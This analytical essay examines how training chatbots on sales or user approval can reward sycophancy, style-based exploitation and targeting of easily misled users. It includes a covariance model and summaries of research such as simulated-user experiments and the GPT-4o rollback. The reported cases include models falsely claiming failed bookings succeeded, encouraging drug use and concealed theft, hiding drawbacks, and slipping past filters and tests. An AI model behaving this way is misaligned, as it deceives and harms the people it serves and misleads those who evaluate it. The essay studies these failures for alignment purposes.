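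The test works well on the human cases. The doctor could explain why she avoided the word "hypertension", but the officer could not explain his slang without spoiling its effect. The test works less well for a style that a model acquired in training, because a model can disclose only what it can detect about itself. If raters preferred answers that echoed them, the model may echo its users without any record of the reason, and it could sincerely say that it is only trying to be clear. Its developer can answer better, because they know what the training rewarded and can test whether a different reward would have produced a different style.

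## Why would rewarding outcomes push style towards exploitation?

A chatbot rewarded for sales gets the same reward whether customers buy because they understand the product or because they like the chatbot. Training therefore strengthens whichever route sells more to each kind of customer. Sometimes that is the better route. If clear explanations sell best to engineers who read every specification, training will make the chatbot clearer with them. If friendly conversation sells best to customers who find specifications tiring, training will make the chatbot chattier with them.

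However, a customer who understands a product may see that it is wrong for her and turn it down, whereas liking the seller gives her no reason to refuse. An outcome reward therefore counts some helpful explanations as failures.

### A hundred customers

Suppose an agent advises 100 customers about a product that suits 60 of them. It can use a plain style or fit its vocabulary to each customer. A third option is to match each customer's way of speaking, act warmly and leave out the product's main drawback.

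| | Suited customers who accept (of 60) | Unsuited customers who accept (of 40) | All acceptances | Suited minus unsuited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Fitted vocabulary | 54 | 4 | 58 | 50 |
| Matched idiom and warmth, drawback left out | 55 | 30 | 85 | 25 |

The third policy scores highest, with 85, if every acceptance adds 1 to the reward. If a suited customer's acceptance adds 1 and an unsuited customer's subtracts 1, fitted vocabulary scores highest, with 50, and the third policy scores lower than the plain style.

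Fitting the vocabulary to the person helps 14 more people see that the product is for them and 6 more see that it isn't. The score for correct decisions rises by 20, but the reward for acceptances rises by only 8, because the 6 new refusals are subtracted from the 14 new acceptances. Switching to the third policy adds another 27 acceptances, 26 of them from people who should have declined.

A perfect adviser would sell to the 60 customers the product suits and turn away the other 40. Any policy that makes more than 60 sales must be selling to some of those 40, so once the agent explains itself well, most of the reward it can still gain comes from selling to people it should turn away.

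The shift towards exploitation is hard to see early on because the first step, from a plain style to vocabulary fitted to the customer, both raises sales and serves customers better. A developer who interviewed customers at that point would find that they had benefited. Sales would then keep climbing as the style became exploitative, and the developer could not tell from the sales figures alone that the reason had changed.

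The numbers are invented, and the third policy changes substance as well as style. Some of its 30 bad sales would probably have happened in any style once the agent stopped mentioning the drawback. But a reward for acceptances does not restrict training to changing only one of them.

### How fast a trait grows

A short calculation shows which traits training will strengthen. Suppose that the starting policy gives reply y the probability p₀(y), and that this reply earns an average reward of r(y) with a given customer. With the usual penalty for straying from the starting policy, the best available compromise is that policy reweighted by reward:

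pₜ(y) = p₀(y) × exp(t × r(y)) / Z(t)

Here t is the strength of the training. At t = 0 the policy hasn't changed, and a weaker penalty means a larger t. Z(t) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let g(y) be any trait that a reply can have, such as 1 if it uses the customer's slang and 0 if it doesn't. The policy's average for the trait is G(t) = Σ g(y) pₜ(y). As t rises, the logarithm of pₜ(y) changes at the rate r(y) − R(t), where R(t) is the policy's current average reward, because R(t) is the derivative of log Z(t). Each probability therefore changes at the rate pₜ(y) × (r(y) − R(t)), which gives:

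dG/dt = Σ g(y) pₜ(y) (r(y) − R(t)) = average of (g × r) − (average of g) × (average of r)

The right-hand side is the covariance of the trait with the reward. It is positive when replies with more of the trait tend to earn higher rewards, even if the trait doesn't cause them. For example, if clarity is rewarded and the clearest replies also happen to be the warmest, warmth will grow along with clarity.

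For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the covariance is s(1 − s) × d, where s is the share of replies that have the trait and d is how much more reward they get on average than replies without it. For the warranty chatbot that gained two sales in 100 by answering slang with slang, d is 0.02. The share of replies using slang grows at 0.0002 per unit of t when it is 1%, and at 0.005, about 25 times as fast, when it is 50%. A style can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

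The same formula shows how the agent's replies in the 100-customer example would change during training. Suppose that at the start 70% of the replies are plain, 29.9% use fitted vocabulary and 0.1% follow the third policy, and that the reward is the share of customers who accept.

| Strength of training (t) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that follow the third policy | 0.1% | 2.4% | 33.5% | 90.1% |
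| Acceptances per 100 customers | 52.4 | 54.6 | 65.3 | 82.2 |
| Suited minus unsuited acceptances | 36.0 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 27.1 |

At t = 20, a third of the replies leave out the drawback, yet the second score is still higher than at the start. A developer who compared only the start with t = 20 would conclude that training had helped customers. The score rises at first because nearly all the early replies are either plain or fitted, and among these, the replies that sell better also serve customers better. Later, most of the variation is between honest and dishonest replies, and the covariance changes sign.

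*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) generalizes this problem by writing a reward as a weighted sum of what it should measure and a spurious feature. In one example, the reward looked predictive in the training data, but training lowers the share of replies that people would truly accept.

Real training only approximates the reweighted policy. *CriticHack* (2026) tested how close the approximation was for robots trained on a reward model's judgements of their actions. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in how often robots chose the wrong object had a rank correlation of 0.89. Handling objects is very different from conversation, but the formula is not specific to any kind of output.

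### Does matching a user's style raise the reward?

The formula implies that training will increase style matching only if matching goes with higher reward, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) collected 314 conversations between people and two chatbots. They told the chatbots to match the user's style, told them to differ from it, or gave neither instruction. Users liked a conversation more when they thought the chatbot's style was similar to their own, with correlations of 0.75 in emotional conversations and 0.67 in informational ones.

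Other people rated the similarity of style in 96 of these conversations. Their ratings had no significant correlation with the users' preferences (−0.19 and 0.19), though the raters often disagreed. A user who enjoys a conversation may feel that the chatbot talks like her even if it doesn't, and training can only select features of the text. The correlation of 0.75 is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a reward would favour actual matching.

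The covariance can also be negative. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people generally preferred less human-like replies, so training on those preferences should make a model sound less human. Consistent with this, *Do language models accommodate their users?* found that instruction-tuned models generally matched their context less closely than pretrained ones.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested which of 23 features predicted people's choices in 15,000 pairs of replies. The features included truthfulness, friendliness and whether a reply matched the user's writing style. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, but people also favoured truthful replies.

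Training can turn even a six-point preference into a large change in behaviour. A reply that wins 56% of comparisons leads by about 0.24 on the usual reward scale, since log(56/44) is 0.24. At t = 10, this lead multiplies the odds of such a reply by exp(2.4), or about 11. Collecting more ratings wouldn't necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that random differences between raters average out, but a bias they share stays in the reward.

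Training can also reinforce a style because it often accompanies qualities that raters value. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work that traces a model's reliance on spurious features to two sources. People may favour the feature itself, or the feature may be correlated with real quality. A model could therefore learn to be warm from raters who cared only about clarity, if the clear replies they chose were also warm.

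### From a covariance to sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the covariance result to explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make models more sycophantic. The paper studies agreement with a user's false belief, which is a matter of substance, but the same mathematics applies to style.

They show that under weak training, agreement grows if agreeing replies earn more on average than corrections. Under strong training, the highest scores matter more. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the other scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, so it grows at first, but by training strength t = 2 the rare high-scoring correction dominates and the model agrees less than it did at the start. Training can't amplify agreement in a model that never endorses the false belief to begin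 with.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

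They then had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies led to more sycophantic choices on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and, as the theory predicts, less sycophantic ones on the other prompts. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

The experiment supports the mechanism better than it supports the figure of 30–40%. The researchers used one set of instructions to produce agreement and another to produce corrections, so the two groups of responses also differed in style. They acknowledge that the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging or confident manner more than agreement itself. One of their prompts is a question about the model's favourite colour that suggests blue, and agreeing with that suggestion hardly misleads anyone.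 The three reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

In this theory, the bias comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person may share the mistake. If so, rewards based on users' own reactions would produce more bias than ratings from outsiders, but they did not test this.

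Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a modest preference for agreement in three sets of human ratings. The preferred reply was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right. They suggest such data could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly. For invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, but −2.3 in a data set designed to capture diverse values. That fits the conjecture about users who rate their own conversations, although the two data sets differ in many other ways.

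A reward can favour agreement even when nobody asks for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring guidelines for values such as supportiveness. For social harmony, the model wrote that the judge should reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on guidelines that stressed each value and, separately, on guidelines that stressed its opposite. Stressing the value produced more inappropriate agreement than stressing its opposite, by 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps and 2.95 after 1,000. They had picked 20 values likely to have this effect. Among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

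Shapira and colleagues propose to correct the reward by subtracting a penalty λ whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(t × r) among the starting policy's agreeing replies and m₀ the average among its corrections. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−tλ), so the two averages balance when:

λ = (1/t) × log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is already the smaller, the penalty is zero. With this correction, training leaves agreement no more common than before, and otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible. The researchers proved this but did not train a model with it. The correction doesn't remove sycophancy that was already there. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a model trained against a faulty one may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

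Penalizing style matching in the same way would be a mistake. In the 100-customer example, a penalty on every kind of adaptation would push the agent back to the plain style. That style scores 30 on suited minus unsuited acceptances, compared with 50 for fitted vocabulary. The penalty has to target the exploitation, which is much harder to detect than slang.

### Treating different customers differently

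The covariance depends on the customer, so an average over all customers can hide it. Suppose warmth raises sales by 10 points with half of customers and lowers sales by 10 points with the rest. Its average effect would be zero, and a chatbot that has to treat everyone alike would gain nothing from it. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart will learn to be warm with the first group and brisk with the second.

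In the 100-customer example, leaving out the drawback wins one more sale than fitting the vocabulary to the customer among the 60 suited customers, and 26 more among the 40 unsuited ones. Suppose the shop fines the agent 0.05 of a sale each time it leaves out the drawback. The fines would total 3 sales for the suited customers, so the agent does better by mentioning the drawback to them, but only 2 sales for the unsuited customers, where leaving it out still gains the agent 24 sales after the fines. An agent that can distinguish the two groups will make 54 good sales and 30 bad ones, and an inspector who reads a sample of its conversations will find most of them in order, because most are with suited customers.

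The agent can use any cue that tends to go with being easy to mislead, such as a vague question, without identifying who is unsuited.

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) examined more than 7,500 conversations and found that users who wrote more toxic prompts also rated toxic replies higher. A model trained on each user's ratings could learn to be abusive with abusive users while remaining polite on average.

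Models also change what they say according to what they know about a user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages written for invented users. Many of the messages contained claims that needed correcting. Putting a profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the message signalled little openness to disagreement and 14% of the time when it signalled a lot. These results show that models can already target their responses to a user, an ability that an outcome reward could strengthen, but they don't show that such a reward caused the differences.

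Preventing a model from adapting to individuals would also have a drawback. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a single averaged reward serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training on the average gives everyone direct answers. She recognizes that personalization risks manipulation but thinks developers can manage the risk by setting safety limits that apply to everyone. Her case for personalization is strong for explanations, since the agent in the example could not have fitted its vocabulary to customers without distinguishing between them. But an agent that can distinguish between customers can also find the ones who are easiest to exploit, so limits on the average reply wouldn't be enough.

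### Would a bad reputation stop it?

A shop that sells 30 people in every 100 something they shouldn't have bought can expect refunds, bad reviews and fewer returning customers. Let c be what each bad sale eventually costs the shop, counted in sales. The third policy is then worth 85 − 30c and fitted vocabulary is worth 58 − 4c, so fitted vocabulary, the honest policy, is more profitable once c exceeds 27/26, or about 1.04.

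That threshold is easy to meet if every unsuited customer discovers the problem. But if only one in 20 does, each discovery has to lose the shop about 21 sales. Someone whose warranty excludes water damage may never drop the phone in water, and someone who does may blame bad luck.

The cost also has to affect the chatbot's training. If the chatbot's reward depends only on whether the customer buys, a refund three months later doesn't change that reward. Reputation can then influence the chatbot only if the shop's managers notice the refunds, trace them to the chatbot and change the reward, even though its sales figures look excellent.

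Human sales agents offer some evidence on whether competition and concern for reputation lead sellers to advise customers well, as opponents of banning life insurance commissions had argued they would. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) sent trained auditors to life insurance agents in India who earned commissions on what they sold. In 60 pilot visits by auditors who needed simple term insurance, agents recommended it only 9% of the time and otherwise recommended much more expensive products tied to investments.

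Sales agents paid on commission responded as much to customers' mistaken beliefs about their needs as to their actual needs, even when correcting the mistake would have earned the agent a higher commission. This may be because contradicting a customer can lose the sale. Agents were also more likely to give bad recommendations to customers who seemed less knowledgeable. Commissions therefore produced both sycophancy and targeting in human agents.

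Some agents may have given bad advice out of ignorance. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar's 2017 version includes a survey of how far poor advice reflected agents' limited knowledge of the products as well as their commissions. A chatbot that knew the products perfectly could still have the same incentive.

Reputation can reward exploitation if the victims are satisfied. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. Such users would leave good reviews and come back, so a company that rewarded its model for customer loyalty instead of sales could make the problem worse.

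Reputation should work better where people use a product often and can quickly tell whether the advice was good. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within minutes that something is wrong, however friendly the assistant was. Advice about insurance, health or relationships may take years to prove wrong, and the user seldom learns what would have happened with different advice.

Competition could help in those cases by letting customers compare advice. In the 2013 version of the insurance study, agents gave better advice when the auditor mentioned having already spoken to another agent, though the abstract of the 2017 version no longer reports this result. Users can consult a second chatbot much more easily than a second insurance agent, but its answer will be a weak check if its developer rewarded the same reactions.

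## What happened when models were trained on people's reactions?

Researchers and companies have trained models on the reactions of simulated and real users. The models usually won more approval, but many also became more flattering, less truthful or less helpful. None of these studies isolated style matching. Some changed a model's tone with everyone, and others changed tone and content together, so they are only indirect evidence about whether training makes a model adapt its style to each user to win approval.

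### Four chatbots and their simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early demonstration. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated each conversation in the best-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-up and each in the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, collected new conversations with it, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

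They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all.

| Setting | The user's situation | What raised the ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encouragement | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Silence about the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the plan |
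| Advice | Is unsure about a risky step, such as trying smoking | The user taking the step, which the simulation made enjoyable | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to keep the stock records consistent so nobody would notice.

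Behaviour like this appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot produced slightly different replies by chance, and training strengthened the ones that users rated highly, so it learned to manipulate people without being shown how. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, about three times the size of the Llama model.

Training mostly changed what the chatbot said. A false claim that a flight is booked, for example, will mislead a customer in any tone. The chatbot's manner also changed, and it told the pharmacist that it was proud of her. But Williams and colleagues did not measure warmth separately, so their results can't show how much of the increase in ratings came from its manner.

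### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is implausible for therapy, since many people would think better of a chatbot that talked them out of a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and others who rated sound advice highly. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, like the notes a real chatbot might keep from earlier conversations. The profiles of gameable users suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles described people who made their own decisions.

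Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbot learned to identify them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave nearly everyone else proper advice.

A model trained with 10% gameable users responded in sharply different ways to two versions of the same man, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. In one profile, he took the chatbot's words as absolute truth, and the model told him to take a small hit. In the other, he was willing to look at what his addiction had done to his family, and the model disputed his belief that he needed the drug to do his job.

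The covariance argument predicts this kind of targeting, which is hard to find by reading conversations. If 2% of conversations involve a gameable user, someone who reads 30 at random has a 55% chance of seeing none of them (0.98³⁰). With 100 conversations, the chance is still about 13%.

The chatbot learned to treat gameable users differently even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced that description with a hint about the user's favourite colour, such as a lucky red armband for gameable users and a blue stress ball for the others. The chatbot learned the difference faster than it had with the original profiles. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may be more careful with users described as gullible, which would slow the learning down.

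The researchers also removed the profiles. When gameable users and other users began with identical messages, the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. So a chatbot that is unsure who it is talking to may also harm people who would have rated good advice more highly.

These follow-ups suggest that almost any feature that correlates with being easy to exploit can serve as a signal, though they didn't test whether a favourite colour would be enough if only 2% of users were gameable. A user's spelling or slang would probably work as a signal too. A chatbot has to notice how someone writes before it can match their style, and it could use the same information to decide whom to mislead.

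### Safety data, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. They first mixed standard safety examples, in which people had marked safer replies as better, into every round of training. This made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. This is probably because a model can learn from the safety examples to refuse dangerous requests in ordinary conversations and still encourage a user whose profile suggests that he will be grateful.

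They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used a detailed list of principles and another that used a five-point scale of harm. The filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter changed the kind of deception. The chatbot stopped saying that failed bookings had succeeded, a claim customers would eventually have found to be false. Instead, it learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Customers who then decided to stay at home might never find out that the tool had failed. The filter often let these replies through, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

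In the therapy and political settings, the filter failed in a different way. It removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned from the remaining borderline ones to behave in ways the filter would have rejected.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The researchers gave their models a test for toxic language and two sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues had developed. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user likes it. Scores often barely changed, even for models whose simulated users had all rewarded bad behaviour. The scores of the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users did not differ from those before training.

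The tests missed the behaviour because a quiz question contains neither a vulnerable user nor a chance to win that user's approval by encouraging something harmful. The behaviour did extend beyond the exact situations used in training. For instance, a model trained in the advice setting also lied about bookings. Adding safety examples made the test scores more misleading, because the scores improved without the therapy chatbot becoming much safer.

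The model's own explanations were no more reliable. When Williams and colleagues had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. They had not trained it on written reasoning, so training on the ratings had apparently changed its justifications as well as its behaviour.

### How realistic are simulated users?

The simulation was plainly artificial in some ways. The booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who took up a risky habit tended to be glad they had. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that training can go wrong even if only a few real users reward bad behaviour. Their argument is convincing for bookings, since customers can't rate a chatbot lower for an error they can't see. It is less certain for therapy, because one language model generated the gullible users and another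 determined what they would like, and real people who depend on a chatbot may be less predictable.

Real feedback is also much scarcer. Every simulated conversation received a rating, but on Meta's chatbot, people leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand. If 2% of users were gameable and reacted at that rate, a million messages would produce about 20 hearts from those users. A small company might never collect enough to learn from, but a chatbot that answers hundreds of millions of messages would collect thousands.

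Repeating the experiment on real people would have been expensive and, in these settings, hard to defend ethically. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions. A model usually has no information about outside judges like these and can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation.

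### Hearts from real users

Meta has tested using real users' reactions as the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the company's chatbot would receive a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

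They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The changes below are relative to the version with no reward for hearts.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
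| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in average length | – | +1% | −2% |

The 28% increase was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% increase is less certain than its p-value of 0.03 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. One person may send many prompts, and some people leave hearts much more readily than others.

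The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length stayed about the same. The experiment is the best available evidence that real users' reactions can reshape a model's style, but it shows a general shift towards warmth rather than closer matching of each user's style. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may have welcomed a warmer tone. Han and colleagues did not report whether the model learned to be warmer with those users than with someone asking about a spreadsheet.

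It is also unclear how much the substance suffered. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, which had learned from trained raters' choices and may have given lower scores to gushing replies as well as to less useful ones. But the model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so its part of the reward would have done little to discourage cheerful replies that were wrong.

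The goodbyes show how training can strengthen a trait that only accompanies the reward. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data, though saying goodbye probably hadn't caused the hearts. The most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is more irritating than manipulative, because the model was exploiting a flaw in its reward rather than a weakness in the user.

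Meta has also used engagement as a goal for the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of the models behind these characters. The main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Meta selected training examples partly by predicting whether real users would keep talking or leave a thumbs-up. In week-long tests, seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

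The twelfth generation was the exception, and the amount of use fell by 2.9% in its live test. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous generation's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against an imperfect reward model, and they now try to keep a new generation's win rate under that model below 65%. This limit protects Meta from a reward that fails to predict engagement, but it doesn't protect users who would be better off talking to the characters less.

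Nie and colleagues also monitor superficial features that might influence the reward, such as emojis, length and stock phrases. They compare how often these appear in preferred and rejected replies, and before and after each stage of training. Most of their measures use only the reply, not the message it answers. If a model began using more emojis with people who used them and fewer with people who didn't, the average could stay the same. Detecting this matching would require comparing each reply with the user's style.

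### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind in a public product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By 27 April, the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two accounts of the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had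 been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI did not publish the real weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering one on the main reward, and the flattering reply scores 0.5 points higher on users' ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and users' ratings 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.14 points higher overall. If each has a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores 0.10 points higher, even though neither the main reward scores nor users' ratings have changed.

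Besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. In a thread on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user complained that the model called people brilliant and visionary, and quoted it as saying, "You are divine and chosen."

OpenAI had checked the update before releasing it. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and user feedback than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

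Those numbers could hardly have settled the matter, because if users' approval had helped push the model towards flattery, a test of user approval would tend to count the flattery as an improvement. The testers who noticed the tone had found a useful warning sign, although the worst problem was what the model encouraged people to do.

Live tests can also mislead developers. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that a model can raise its score without getting better at any task if it steers users towards tasks it already does well, for instance by offering an easy follow-up. Similarly, the booking chatbot avoided bad ratings by talking customers out of their trips.

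The episode is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment would be. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison between the update and an otherwise identical model trained without users' ratings. Its accounts also don't show whether the update matched users' style more closely, because the research on "mirroring" that it mentioned was not yet part of its release process.

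Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to let some users try models earlier and to offer more control over ChatGPT's personality. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction too, but this may not help where flattery keeps users satisfied.

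Complaints continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. They searched for words associated with sycophancy, so their sample can't show how common it was. Some people had detected sycophancy by proposing deliberately bad business ideas to ChatGPT or by asking other chatbots the same question. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the affirmation.

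Many of the Reddit users recognized flattery by its vocabulary, such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic" at the start of a reply. A chatbot that wrote the way they did would not give them that clue.

### Winning over an audience

A company may also want a model to win customers or voters who never rate a conversation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. The models wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or article, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on the messages that most of the simulated people preferred. In one version, the models also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

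The table gives the results for that version. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally. GPT-4o judged how many messages contained false or misleading claims.

| | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
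| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. In one pitch, the trained model said a watch had a silicone case, though the product description didn't state the case's material. In one post, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

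The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. It reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% rise in sales, but these figures come from different training methods. In the paper's table, the 14.0% rise is an increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more deceptive pitches in a test of 1,024. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is more substantial, at roughly 32 more posts in 1,024.

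El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again, by averages of 18% and 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The tendency to write misleading pitches and populist language therefore looks more robust than the tendency to produce disinformation.

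Most of the trained Llama model's extra success seems to have come from something other than detectable falsehoods. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of its sales pitches. Even if every flagged pitch won and would otherwise have had an even chance, those pitches would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 points by which the model's win rate exceeded 50%. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many misleading pitches, the rest must have come from better writing, a different emphasis or a more appealing style.

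The simulated audience may have rewarded a kind of style matching. El and Zou acknowledge that simulated people might favour messages that resemble their own writing, and all of theirs wrote like GPT-4o-mini. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But the researchers did not separate style from content for either audience. The model also wrote each message for 20 people at once without knowing who they were, so it could not adapt to individuals.

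### Learning to be supportive

The 2026 study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues complicates the idea that models flatter people simply because human raters like flattery. Raters in their data modestly preferred agreement, but the preference varied with the source. In votes by Chatbot Arena users, the gap between more and less agreeable replies was 7.8 percentage points when the stakes for the user were low and 16.3 points when they were high. Among crowdworkers whom Anthropic had asked to choose the more helpful reply, the gap fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes. If this difference is real, users' own reactions may be least reliable as a reward on the questions where bad advice would do the most harm. However, the two groups rated different conversations, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on either set of ratings.

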